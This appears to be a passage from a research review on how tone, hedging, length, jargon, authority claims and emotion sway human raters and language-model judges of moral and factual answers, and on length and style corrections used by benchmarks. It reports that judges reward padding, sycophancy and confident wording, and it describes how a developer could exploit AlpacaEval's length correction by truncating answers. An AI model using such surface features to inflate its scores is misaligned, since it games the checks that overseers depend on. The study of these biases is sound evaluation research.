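The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, and the workers reported the fewest there. The workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in the cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in the assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction and concede that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. Even so, the opposite pattern in the workers' reports is hard to explain unless tone affected how closely they checked the answers or how much of them they believed.

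Hosking and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.68) between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated its overall quality. This is weaker evidence about tone because the people who scored assertiveness judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer could score highly just for being convincing. Asking a model to sound unsure also changed what it wrote, so a rater could mark an answer down for its content rather than its tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% of answers to 24%, and one model, when asked how to make sloe gin, said it didn't know how and described ordinary gin instead.

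Moral justifications also contain factual claims. The bad answer to the teacher relied on the prediction that nobody would find out, and a rater might be less likely to question that prediction if the writer sounded certain. It is harder to say whether a confident tone also hides weak moral reasons. Hosking's team could count the errors the workers missed, but there is no comparable way to count how often raters fail to notice that a writer has given a consideration too much weight.

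### Hedged answers and plain ones

Hedges seem to lower an answer's chances of being chosen, though only slightly. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets, one of them labelled synthetic, for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%).

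Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of answers and found that raters chose plain answers 9% more often than answers that expressed certainty, and hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. They conclude that people are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of explicit certainty.

One of their experiments suggests that readers treat a statement without a hedge as already confident. Twenty-five people saw questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up later. They relied on the model nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and almost as often when it was simply "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. If raters of moral texts do the same, the hedged answer about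 the broken promise should get lower ratings than the plain one, but adding "without any question" to the plain one should barely raise its ratings.

The hedged answers in the preference data may have been worse, so the data don't establish that raters were unfair to them. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions, answers with hedges were correct 32% of the time, and answers expressing certainty were correct 53% of the time. If the answers in the preference data followed the same pattern, a hedge was a useful warning of error, and raters were partly right to take it into account. To separate the effect of a hedge from the quality of the answer, researchers would need to show raters the same answer with and without the hedge.

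Even a small dislike of hedges can affect how models write. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, Zhou and colleagues found that base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while models trained on human feedback did the reverse. These tests used factual questions, but the training may also make models' moral justifications sound more certain.

### Objections that a text mentions or answers

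We can learn little about caveats from the experiments on confidence, because caveats add content. The closest research is on two-sided messages, which include an argument against their own conclusion. Someone who thinks the teacher should leave the mark alone might add, "Some people would say that the student needs the money." They could then answer that objection by continuing, "but the student who earned the scholarship may need it just as much."

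In a 1999 meta-analysis, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that, on average, messages that raise an objection and answer it are somewhat more persuasive than messages that leave it out, and messages that raise it without answering it are slightly less persuasive. We would expect this if readers pay attention to the content, because an unanswered objection gives them a reason to reject the conclusion and a good reply removes such a reason.

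But a text can get higher ratings without being more persuasive. A reader may admire a writer for admitting that the student needs the money and still be less convinced that the teacher should do nothing. Leaving that objection unanswered could raise ratings in a study that asked which text was fairer or more thoughtful, even if it made the text less persuasive.

Raters would also be partly right to give an argument a higher rating for answering an objection, since by Blair's standards a good argument deals with legitimate objections. Researchers could test whether raters reward the mere form of a reply by replacing it with an empty one of similar length, such as "but that is not really what matters in a situation like this one."

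Exceptions such as "unless you had fallen ill" narrow the verdict without arguing against it. A narrower claim is easier to defend, so a careful rater might score it higher. But the exception is of little use to someone who isn't ill, and a rater who wanted a direct answer could find it evasive.

### Tone in moral advice

A 2026 experiment suggests that the best tone for moral advice depends on what is at stake. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people in China chat with a bot about personal stress. The bot was either warm, expressing care and using emojis, or "competent", meaning formal, logical and efficient. Participants then read a dilemma involving either a risk of death or a lesser harm. The bot gave a prewritten recommendation, either to accept a smaller harm to prevent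 a larger one or to refuse to cause harm.

Style alone had little effect on how moral the bot seemed. In the less severe dilemmas, people generally trusted the warm bot more and thought it more capable of moral emotion. In the life-and-death dilemmas, they attributed more moral agency and emotion to the competent bot, particularly when it recommended accepting a smaller harm. Zhang interprets these results to mean that people want advice whose style fits the seriousness of the decision.

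This account is plausible, but it rests on differences between fairly small groups. Two styles, two levels of severity and two recommendations make eight combinations, with about 56 people in each if the groups were equal. The participants also rated the bot rather than the quality of its reasons, and they knew they were talking to a machine. Most importantly for hedging, the competent style was formal and logical, which is not the same as certain. Both formal and warm advice can be either hedged or confident.

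A chatbot's warmth may have little effect on how far people follow its moral advice. In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis by Oleksa (2026), 108 people judged four moral dilemmas, received advice from a chatbot and could then revise their judgments. The chatbots gave the same advice in substance, but one expressed care, another presented the problem as a shared one and a third was neutral. Participants moved toward the advice by similar amounts in all three groups. However, they also perceived little difference between the chatbots, so a more noticeable tone might still have an effect. An exploratory analysis found that the caring chatbot had more influence than the neutral one on people who had been unsure of their first judgment.

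A larger study, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), compared texts that differed in how often they used "I think". It took 520 answers by panelists on *Question Time*, a BBC political debate program, and had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions while impersonating the same people, in about 200 words and a conversational tone. A representative sample of 948 British adults, who didn't know that a model had written any of the answers, rated the model's versions as much more coherent and relevant, whether they saw one answer at a time or compared two.

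The panelists often used phrases such as "I think" and "in my opinion", and the model rarely did. The model still got high ratings, and the panelists didn't outscore it. But the answers differed in so many other ways that we can't tell whether the phrases lowered the panelists' ratings, raised them or had no effect.

Much of the difference in relevance may have come from content. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 pairs of answers that participants had judged to differ in meaning. Only the model had addressed the question in 14 of them, and only the panelist had in two. The panelists were also speaking live on television, and what people say while thinking aloud tends to be less coherent than prepared text. They may have said "I think" to start a sentence or claim a position as their own, without meaning to express doubt.

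Herbold and colleagues state that differences in style did not influence the ratings, but none of the 17 statistical tests they list relates an answer's style to its rating. The tests compare the two groups of answers on style and, separately, on ratings. Hedges may therefore have lowered ratings, but the study provides no direct evidence that they did.

### Why a moral hedge may be different

Participants in the experiments on factual questions had little knowledge of their own, so the source's confidence was one of their few clues to the right answer. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose capitals that few people know, and Sah and colleagues told participants that the adviser had seen full-length photographs.

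A confident tone could push individual ratings further apart without changing the average much, because people usually already have opinions on questions such as whether it is wrong to break a promise. A rater who thinks it is wrong to cancel on a friend may like a firm statement of that view, while one who disagrees may find it arrogant. In four studies of moral advice from AI and human advisers, Wolff found that persuasion depended mainly on whether people agreed with the advice, whether they found it useful and what the dilemma was.

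A hedge can also mean something different in a moral text. "Perhaps it's Port Vila" suggests that the writer doesn't know the capital of Vanuatu, while a moral hedge may only reflect how evenly balanced the reasons are. Palmeira and Heath's results came from forecasts on topics such as sports and finance. If they extend to morality, reflective raters should prefer some doubt in an answer about a difficult family conflict but have no such preference in an answer about armed robbery.

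Raters of moral justifications also resemble the people in Sah's experiment who got no feedback, because nobody later tells them the correct verdict. A confident writer who is wrong may therefore never lose credibility as the confident witness did. The closest thing to an exposed error is an inconsistency. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) reports that ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five when the researchers varied the wording of the question. Someone who saw only one of those answers could not have known that ChatGPT was inconsistent. If raters saw both, Tenney's findings suggest that confident answers would lose more credibility than hedged ones.

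Confidence might also raise moral ratings indirectly by making the writer seem more intelligent. In nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* found that people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 758 people and found that those who saw language models as more intelligent also saw them as more capable of moral judgment. Both papers examined beliefs about AI systems and did not test the effect of a text's tone. But if a confident tone makes the writer of a moral text seem more knowledgeable, as confident forecasts did for Price and Stone's adviser, it could also make the writer seem more moral. The benefit might be limited to some questions, since a writer who sounds certain about someone else's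 dilemma could easily seem less compassionate.

Hedging probably lowers moral ratings slightly more often than it raises them. Evidence from factual questions mostly points that way, and moral raters rarely see the errors that would make them regret trusting a confident writer. The most likely exception is hard dilemmas, especially with reflective raters. So models probably don't get high ratings because they hedge, and where they hedge less than people do, that may help them a little. A difference in hedging can't account for much of GPT-4's lead over the students, because Aharoni's team had cut phrases such as "In my opinion" from both sets of texts. Caveats could still have contributed to a lead like that, since a caveat that answers an objection the human writer overlooked adds a reason as well as a careful tone.

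## Whether automated graders and language-model judges share these tendencies

Software now rates many moral justifications, including those in *MoReBench*. An automated judge trained on human choices may share people's preferences about presentation, exaggerate them or reverse them. Most of the evidence comes from factual, medical and everyday questions, but some patterns are strong enough to matter for moral texts too.

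### Essay graders and the BABEL generator

Older essay-scoring programs scored measurable features that tend to accompany good writing, without following the argument. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, by Perelman, a critic of the SAT essay, calls these features numerical proxies. Perelman exposed the weakness of this approach with the BABEL Generator, a program that writes meaningless essays from a few prompt words. According to Perelman's *BABEL Generator* page, the essays consistently got high scores on every system tested, including e-rater, which supplies one of the two scores for each essay in the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. Education Week (2014) describes a BABEL essay that scored 5.4 out of 6, in the 90th percentile.

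The experimenters later made longer essays by shuffling together the sentences of two short ones. E-rater still gave high scores and favored length, more paragraphs, and long or rare words, according to a commentary published by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado.

Researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which makes e-rater, responded with a filter for nonsense essays generated by BABEL. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, found that it could flag these essays without harming a large set of essays written in good faith. They acknowledge that nonsense is only one way to game a grader. This kind of filter would not catch a sensible but padded essay.

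Language models respond to a text's meaning as well as its surface, but some language-model judges still give high scores to long, irrelevant answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical experiment by another team in which long answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

### Answers that differ in one feature

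To find out whether language-model judges and people differ in what they prefer, researchers need to show both the same pairs of sensible answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features of models' writing: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

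The study used 100 questions per feature. A model rewrote an answer to each question to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both answers in each pair were model rewrites. In the example for jargon, a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Three people compared the answers in each pair, and the study used the majority preference. Four reward models and three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) assessed the same pairs.

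Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with the exaggerated feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from that of the human majority.

Suppose people prefer the answer with more jargon in 30 of 100 pairs and a reward model prefers it in 70. The model's skew is 70%, compared with 30% for people. Its miscalibration is at least 40%, and would be 100% if the model and the majority disagreed about every pair. A model that chose at random would have a miscalibration of about 50%.

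Across all the features, the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of comparisons. They preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and the structured one in 89.5%. People liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with people about structure in only about 15% of pairs. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

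The language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred sycophantic answers in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred them in about half. The reward models preferred sycophantic answers about as often as people did.

Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, which means people slightly disfavored these features overall. Since people favored lists, their average correlation for the other four features must have been below −0.12.

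The reward models could have picked up this bias from fairly small imbalances in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from those data, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For structure, the figure was 65.5%. If a reward model can't detect which of two answers has better reasons but has learned that people choose answers with jargon slightly more often, it will score the answer with jargon slightly higher every time.

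Some of the disagreement may come from the method. People could call a pair a tie, which counted as not preferring the exaggerated answer, whereas a reward model nearly always scores one answer higher. The pairs also differ in more than one feature. In the published example for length, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds a recommendation to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. A judge that picks this version may be rewarding the extra advice or the technical term rather than the length.

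Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by retraining them. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the answer people had rejected, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1), and by only 3.4 points for length. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

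Retraining slightly increased the models' disagreement with people about lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and about sycophantic answers, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The new pairs always put the feature in the worse answer, so they train a model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. This helps when a model favors a feature more than people do, but the models had already favored lists as much as people did.

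### Longer answers

Newer studies find that language-model judges tend to choose longer texts, though few of these studies compare the judges with people. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and had four language-model judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. That share fell to about 57% after the models revised their summaries to about a tenth of the article's length.

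Length may not account for the whole drop. Some summarizers kept to a requested length much better than others, so the longer summaries probably came mostly from certain models, which may also have written better summaries. After the revision, winning summaries were only about one word longer on average, which is too little to explain a 57% win rate by itself. Judges may have been responding to something else correlated with length. Without human ratings of the same summaries, we can't tell whether people would have chosen differently.

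Once the lengths were similar, the judges' choices depended heavily on the order of the summaries. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24–53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when a difference in quality is hard to detect. Judges may rely on length in a similar way when two moral justifications are about equally good.

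In their own medical study, Ansari and colleagues tested judges from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better, after accounting for which model had written them and where they appeared in the list. In simulated consultations, the difference ranged from 1.66 to 3.00 places.

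Moving up one place means beating one more of seven competitors, so moving up 1.31 places would raise an answer's win rate from 50% to about 69%. If each doubling of length adds the same amount to the log-odds of winning in the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that is a quarter longer would win about 56% of the time. In Aharoni's moral Turing test, GPT-4's texts were a quarter longer than the students', and their estimated win rate among human raters was 57%. Length alone could produce almost as large a lead with an automated judge that has this length effect.

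That is probably an upper estimate, because longer medical answers may be more complete, and completeness was one of the five criteria the judges scored. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so there is no human figure to compare with the judges'.

Speech offers a more direct comparison. For *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people and models compared spoken replies from various systems.

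| Judge | Preferred the longer reply | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 53.6–59.3% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 55.2–59.0% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 56.7–60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 50.1–53.9% |

Only Qwen-Omni-Turbo showed a noticeably stronger length bias than people, and its interval overlaps the human one, though Du and colleagues conclude that models are more biased than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge that agreed with people most, favored longer replies less than they did.

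*AudioJudge* (2025) provides better evidence that model judges can favor length more than people do. It examined pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equal, and every model tested chose the longer answer significantly more often. The bias hardly affected the overall ranking of the systems being judged, because it mattered mainly in close comparisons and did not favor any particular system.

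Judges also differ in how they respond to padding. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) padded 50 answers to almost three times their length, so an unbiased judge should have rated each original and its padded version a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. The negative scores reflect net differences of only two and six pairs, so they are weak evidence of a preference for short answers, but they do suggest that not all judges favor padding.

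Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by length when judging speech but among the most affected by padding when judging text. A judge's length bias therefore seems to depend on the task, so low bias on one test may not hold for moral justifications.

Some of what looks like a length bias may be a preference for detail. Judges of answers about images often favor the more informative answer even when it is wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 percentage points higher when the more informative answer was the right one than when it was the wrong one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports that equalizing the answers' lengths still left a gap of 44.6 points. The judges often answered correctly when asked the question directly, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain their errors. A judge of moral texts might similarly credit an answer for listing more considerations without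 checking that they apply to the case.

### Hedges and expressions of certainty

Language-model judges seem to penalize hedges more than people do. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added hedges such as "I'm not sure" or expressions of certainty such as "I am confident that" to answers to factual questions. Each judge was given a reference answer and only had to decide whether the other answer was correct. The table gives the share of correct answers, all originally written by GPT-4, that each judge accepted.

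| Judge | Plain | With certainty | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the correct answers it would otherwise have accepted when they were hedged, even though it had the answer key. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more lenient toward hedged answers. Nine people did the same task with a sample of 100 answers, and their accuracy barely changed (87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for answers expressing certainty and 87.0% for hedged answers).

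Some of the hedges were strong. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge might treat as a refusal. A mild "probably" in a moral justification may lower the rating less.

In another test, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer without a reference answer. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both were plain, 90.9% when only the correct one expressed certainty, and 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged. This order broadly matches the human preference data described earlier, so the judges may have learned the direction of this bias from people. Unlike the people in Lee's study, however, several of the judges could not ignore the hedge when asked only about correctness.

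The penalty for hedging can change which model seems better. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers lowered this to 22.8%.

The effect of a confident tone is harder to isolate because many tests change both answers at once. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs wrong answers that use phrases such as "It is definitively established that" with right answers that use "It is possible that". If a judge picks the wrong answer, the confident wording may have raised that answer's score, or the hedging may have lowered the other's.

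Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several features in a similar way in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, then added a feature to the worse answer and removed or weakened it in the better one. The table shows how often a judge that had first chosen the better answer switched to the worse one.

| Judge | Length | Confident tone | Citations or authority |
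|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 35.3% | 28.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 15.5% | 6.3% | 3.6% |

The last judge is a reward model. For all five judges, length caused the most switches and authority the fewest. The figures include some switches that would have happened anyway, because a judge can change its verdict when it sees the same pair twice. But the figures for length may be too low. The researchers wanted to remove pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, so they discarded any pair on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human verdict. In Soumik's test, that model strongly favored padded answers, so the filter may have removed some of the pairs in which padding was most persuasive.

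In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), researchers made one of two answers more assertive. With an ordinary prompt, this shifted the judges' verdicts by about 4 to 11 percentage points. It also affected the judges' explanations, about half to two-thirds of which were in line with the more assertive wording. A judge's explanation may therefore give reasons for a verdict that the tone helped produce, so reading it is not a reliable way to detect the bias.

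These results suggest that language-model judges share people's tendency to favor assured answers over doubtful ones. It is less clear whether they favor explicit certainty over a plain statement, since Lee and colleagues mostly found that they preferred the plain statement.

### Authority and emotion

Stronger judges were fairly resistant to invented authorities in Zhou and Huang's tests, but judges in other experiments were swayed by appeals to authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites research in which such appeals raised scores even when the prompt warned the judge about them. In the paper's own experiments, judges could check facts themselves. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still failed the work because a supposed expert had wrongly flagged a problem.

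*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) cites an earlier study in which fake references swayed both human and language-model judges. The bias therefore seems to run in the same direction for both, but there is too little evidence to say whether it is stronger in people or in models.

The authority cited in a moral text is usually a philosopher or a principle. "As Kant argued, it would be wrong to raise her mark" names an authority but gives no reason. If the writer adds that the teacher couldn't want every teacher to raise marks in the same way, the reference to Kant points to an argument. A judge that rewards the name alone would score both answers highly.

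Emotional wording may also matter. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. When they rewrote the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The decision models were more biased than ordinary language-model judges from 2026, though the same prompts tended to mislead both.

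The questions in that test came from mathematics and science, where an angry or fearful answer is odd and a judge might reasonably mark it down as unclear. Sadness about a dying patient would be more fitting in a moral justification. A judge that had learned to penalize emotion in general could undervalue a compassionate human answer and favor a model's more even tone.

### What this means for moral benchmarks

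Moral benchmarks give judges less to check answers against than most of these tests did. Lee's judges had the correct answer, and hedging still affected their judgments. For a moral dilemma, a judge has at most a list of criteria, many of them open to interpretation.

Vagueness may be the most serious problem. Someone could tell the teacher that increasing the mark "raises important questions of fairness, integrity, trust and the wider school community". This sounds comprehensive, but "The student who earned the scholarship would lose it" gives the teacher a much better reason not to do it. If automated judges of moral reasoning resemble the ones that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, they could prefer the first answer more often than people would.

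A precise rubric should help, because a criterion such as "identifies the student who would lose the scholarship" is harder to meet with general talk of fairness than one such as "considers the interests of others". Du and colleagues found that judges agreed with people more when checking specific criteria than when choosing between two replies. But in the medical study, longer answers got higher rubric scores as well as better ranks, so scoring by criteria does not remove the association with length.

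Checking whether a judge agrees with people, as Chiu's team did for *MoReBench*, is necessary but may not reveal these biases. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested two reward models that matched human preferences almost equally often on unaltered answers (83.1% and 83.0%). After they added misleading features, one model switched to the worse answer in 23.3% of the cases it had first judged correctly, and the other in 11.4%. To test for bias, researchers therefore need pairs in which the answer with the better moral reasons is presented less attractively.

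A length bias matters less when a benchmark compares systems that write answers of similar length, as in *AudioJudge*, because it then favors none of them. When a benchmark compares people with models, the texts often differ in length, vocabulary and polish in the same direction on every dilemma. Adding more dilemmas would then make the result more precise without removing the bias.

Language-model judges may also favor a style that resembles their own. Ansari and colleagues found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The judges were not told who had written the answers, and revealing the names slightly weakened the effect. The effect may come from shared style or from shared ideas about what makes a good answer. In both cases, hiding the source would not prevent a language-model judge from favoring justifications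 that resemble its own.

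## Which controls remove the effect of presentation, and what else they remove

Researchers can make texts alike in presentation before anyone rates them, correct the ratings afterwards, or change how raters work. Each control depends on an assumption about which differences between texts are only presentation. If that assumption is wrong, the control removes good reasons along with the style, or leaves some of the style in place.

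### Making texts the same length

The simplest control is a cap on length. It works only if every writer can fit their reasons under the limit and uses about the same amount of the space. Under Aharoni's 600-character limit, GPT-4's texts were still a quarter longer than the students'. A very tight limit, such as the 36-word one mentioned earlier, does not leave every writer enough room for their reasons.

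Shortening an answer can lower its rating even when the writer chooses what to cut. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) studies a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 everyday instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. When instructed to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% against its own ordinary answers. The judge may have been biased against short answers, or the concise answers may have left out something useful.

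Truncating the longer text to the length of the shorter one is riskier because the cut falls at the length limit, whatever content follows it. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers at sentence boundaries, from an average of 485 words to 182. Five language-model judges preferred the complete answer in 88–100% of pairs, which was correct because the cut answers had lost content. Cutting the teacher's 85-word answer to 25 words would keep the point about what a mark should show but remove the mention of the student who would lose the scholarship.

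Researchers can match texts for length without changing them by selecting pairs that are already similar in length. This assumes that the selected texts are typical of their sources. In Aharoni's experiment, the shortest student text was much shorter than anything GPT-4 wrote, so matching would exclude the shortest student texts. If those also had the least substance, the remaining students would look better than students in general, and the gap with GPT-4 would shrink partly because of the selection.

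Researchers can also ask a model to write to a target length, which at least lets it select what to keep. To reverse the lengths of legal answers, Yang and colleagues had the model regenerate each answer with an adjusted word count until it came within 5% of the target. This method controls length closely but doesn't control which content the model includes.

### Adjusting the ratings for length

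Regression adjustment leaves the texts alone and estimates what the ratings would have been at equal length. Suppose researchers compare many human and model justifications and fit this formula:

P(model preferred) = sigmoid(0.2 + 0.5*d*)

Here sigmoid(*x*) is 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), the curve used in the Bradley–Terry model, and *d* is how many standard deviations longer the model's text is than the human text. The model's advantage is 0.2 at equal length, and each standard deviation of extra length goes with a further 0.5.

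When the model's text is one standard deviation longer, the formula gives sigmoid(0.7), so the model wins 67% of the time. An ordinary length correction sets *d* to zero, which gives sigmoid(0.2), or 55%. But if half of the length coefficient reflects reasons that the longer texts added, that half should stay in the estimate. The fair figure is then sigmoid(0.2 + 0.25), or about 61%.

We can't tell from the regression which of these figures to use, but an experiment with padded texts could help. If padding alone raised the sum inside the brackets by 0.25 per standard deviation, the other 0.25 could come from added reasons, and 61% would be a reasonable estimate.

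AlpacaEval's correction works in the same way with more terms:

P(model preferred) = sigmoid[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(length gap / standard deviation of the gap) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

The first term is the difference in strength between the model (*m*) and the baseline (*b*). The second is the effect of length, and the third allows for some instructions (*x*) being harder than others. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less, so a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of two as 0.96. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

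The correction made it much harder to change a model's score by changing the length of its answers. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. The corrected rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers still scored about eight percentage points below the ordinary ones, which could be a remaining effect of length or a result of what they left out.

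An earlier version of GPT-4 rose 20 places in the rankings, and its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model based on Mistral, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places.

Dubois and colleagues also compared the benchmark's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the correction (*p* = 0.07). This suggests that the automated judge had given length more weight than human voters did. The corrected scores may still have some length bias, since the voters may have one too.

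The length correction needs both long and short answers from every model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, so some corrected win rates may be wrong. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the data contain no comparisons at equal length, and the formula has to extrapolate. This could easily happen in a moral study where the model writes a long paragraph for every dilemma and people write two sentences.

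A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but because its normal-length answers were good, a simple regression predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

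A cruder method averages a model's win rate when its answer is longer with its win rate when its answer is shorter. It did far worse, putting the same set 40.8 points above its raw score. Nobody is likely to sabotage a moral study this way, but the same error would arise if some writers gave very short answers whenever they had nothing good to say.

Dubois and colleagues call length one of the "undesirable mediators" between a model and its rating. They therefore accept that a model affects its rating partly through the length of its answers, and they choose to remove that whole effect. Removing it may be sensible for everyday instructions, but it is harder to defend for moral justifications.

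### Adjusting for several features at once

Chatbot Arena's own correction covers formatting as well as length. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the numbers of tokens, headings, bold passages and lists.

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(*a* − *b* + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, divided by the sum of their values and then put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Before scaling, a 20-token gap gives about 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

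Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time, compared with about 51% for an answer one standard deviation higher in its use of lists.

The table shows how some models' ranks changed. Markdown is the set of symbols that produces headings, bold text and lists.

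| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while controlling for length alone moved it up only two. The markdown coefficients are small when the formula also includes length, but when LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the higher coefficient included some of the effect of length.

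The length term can pick up the effect of good reasons in the same way, since the formula doesn't measure the quality of reasons. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its steps, which may make it both longer and better. It also warns that the analysis is observational.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds controls for the number of emojis and for tone, which a language model rates on five levels from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

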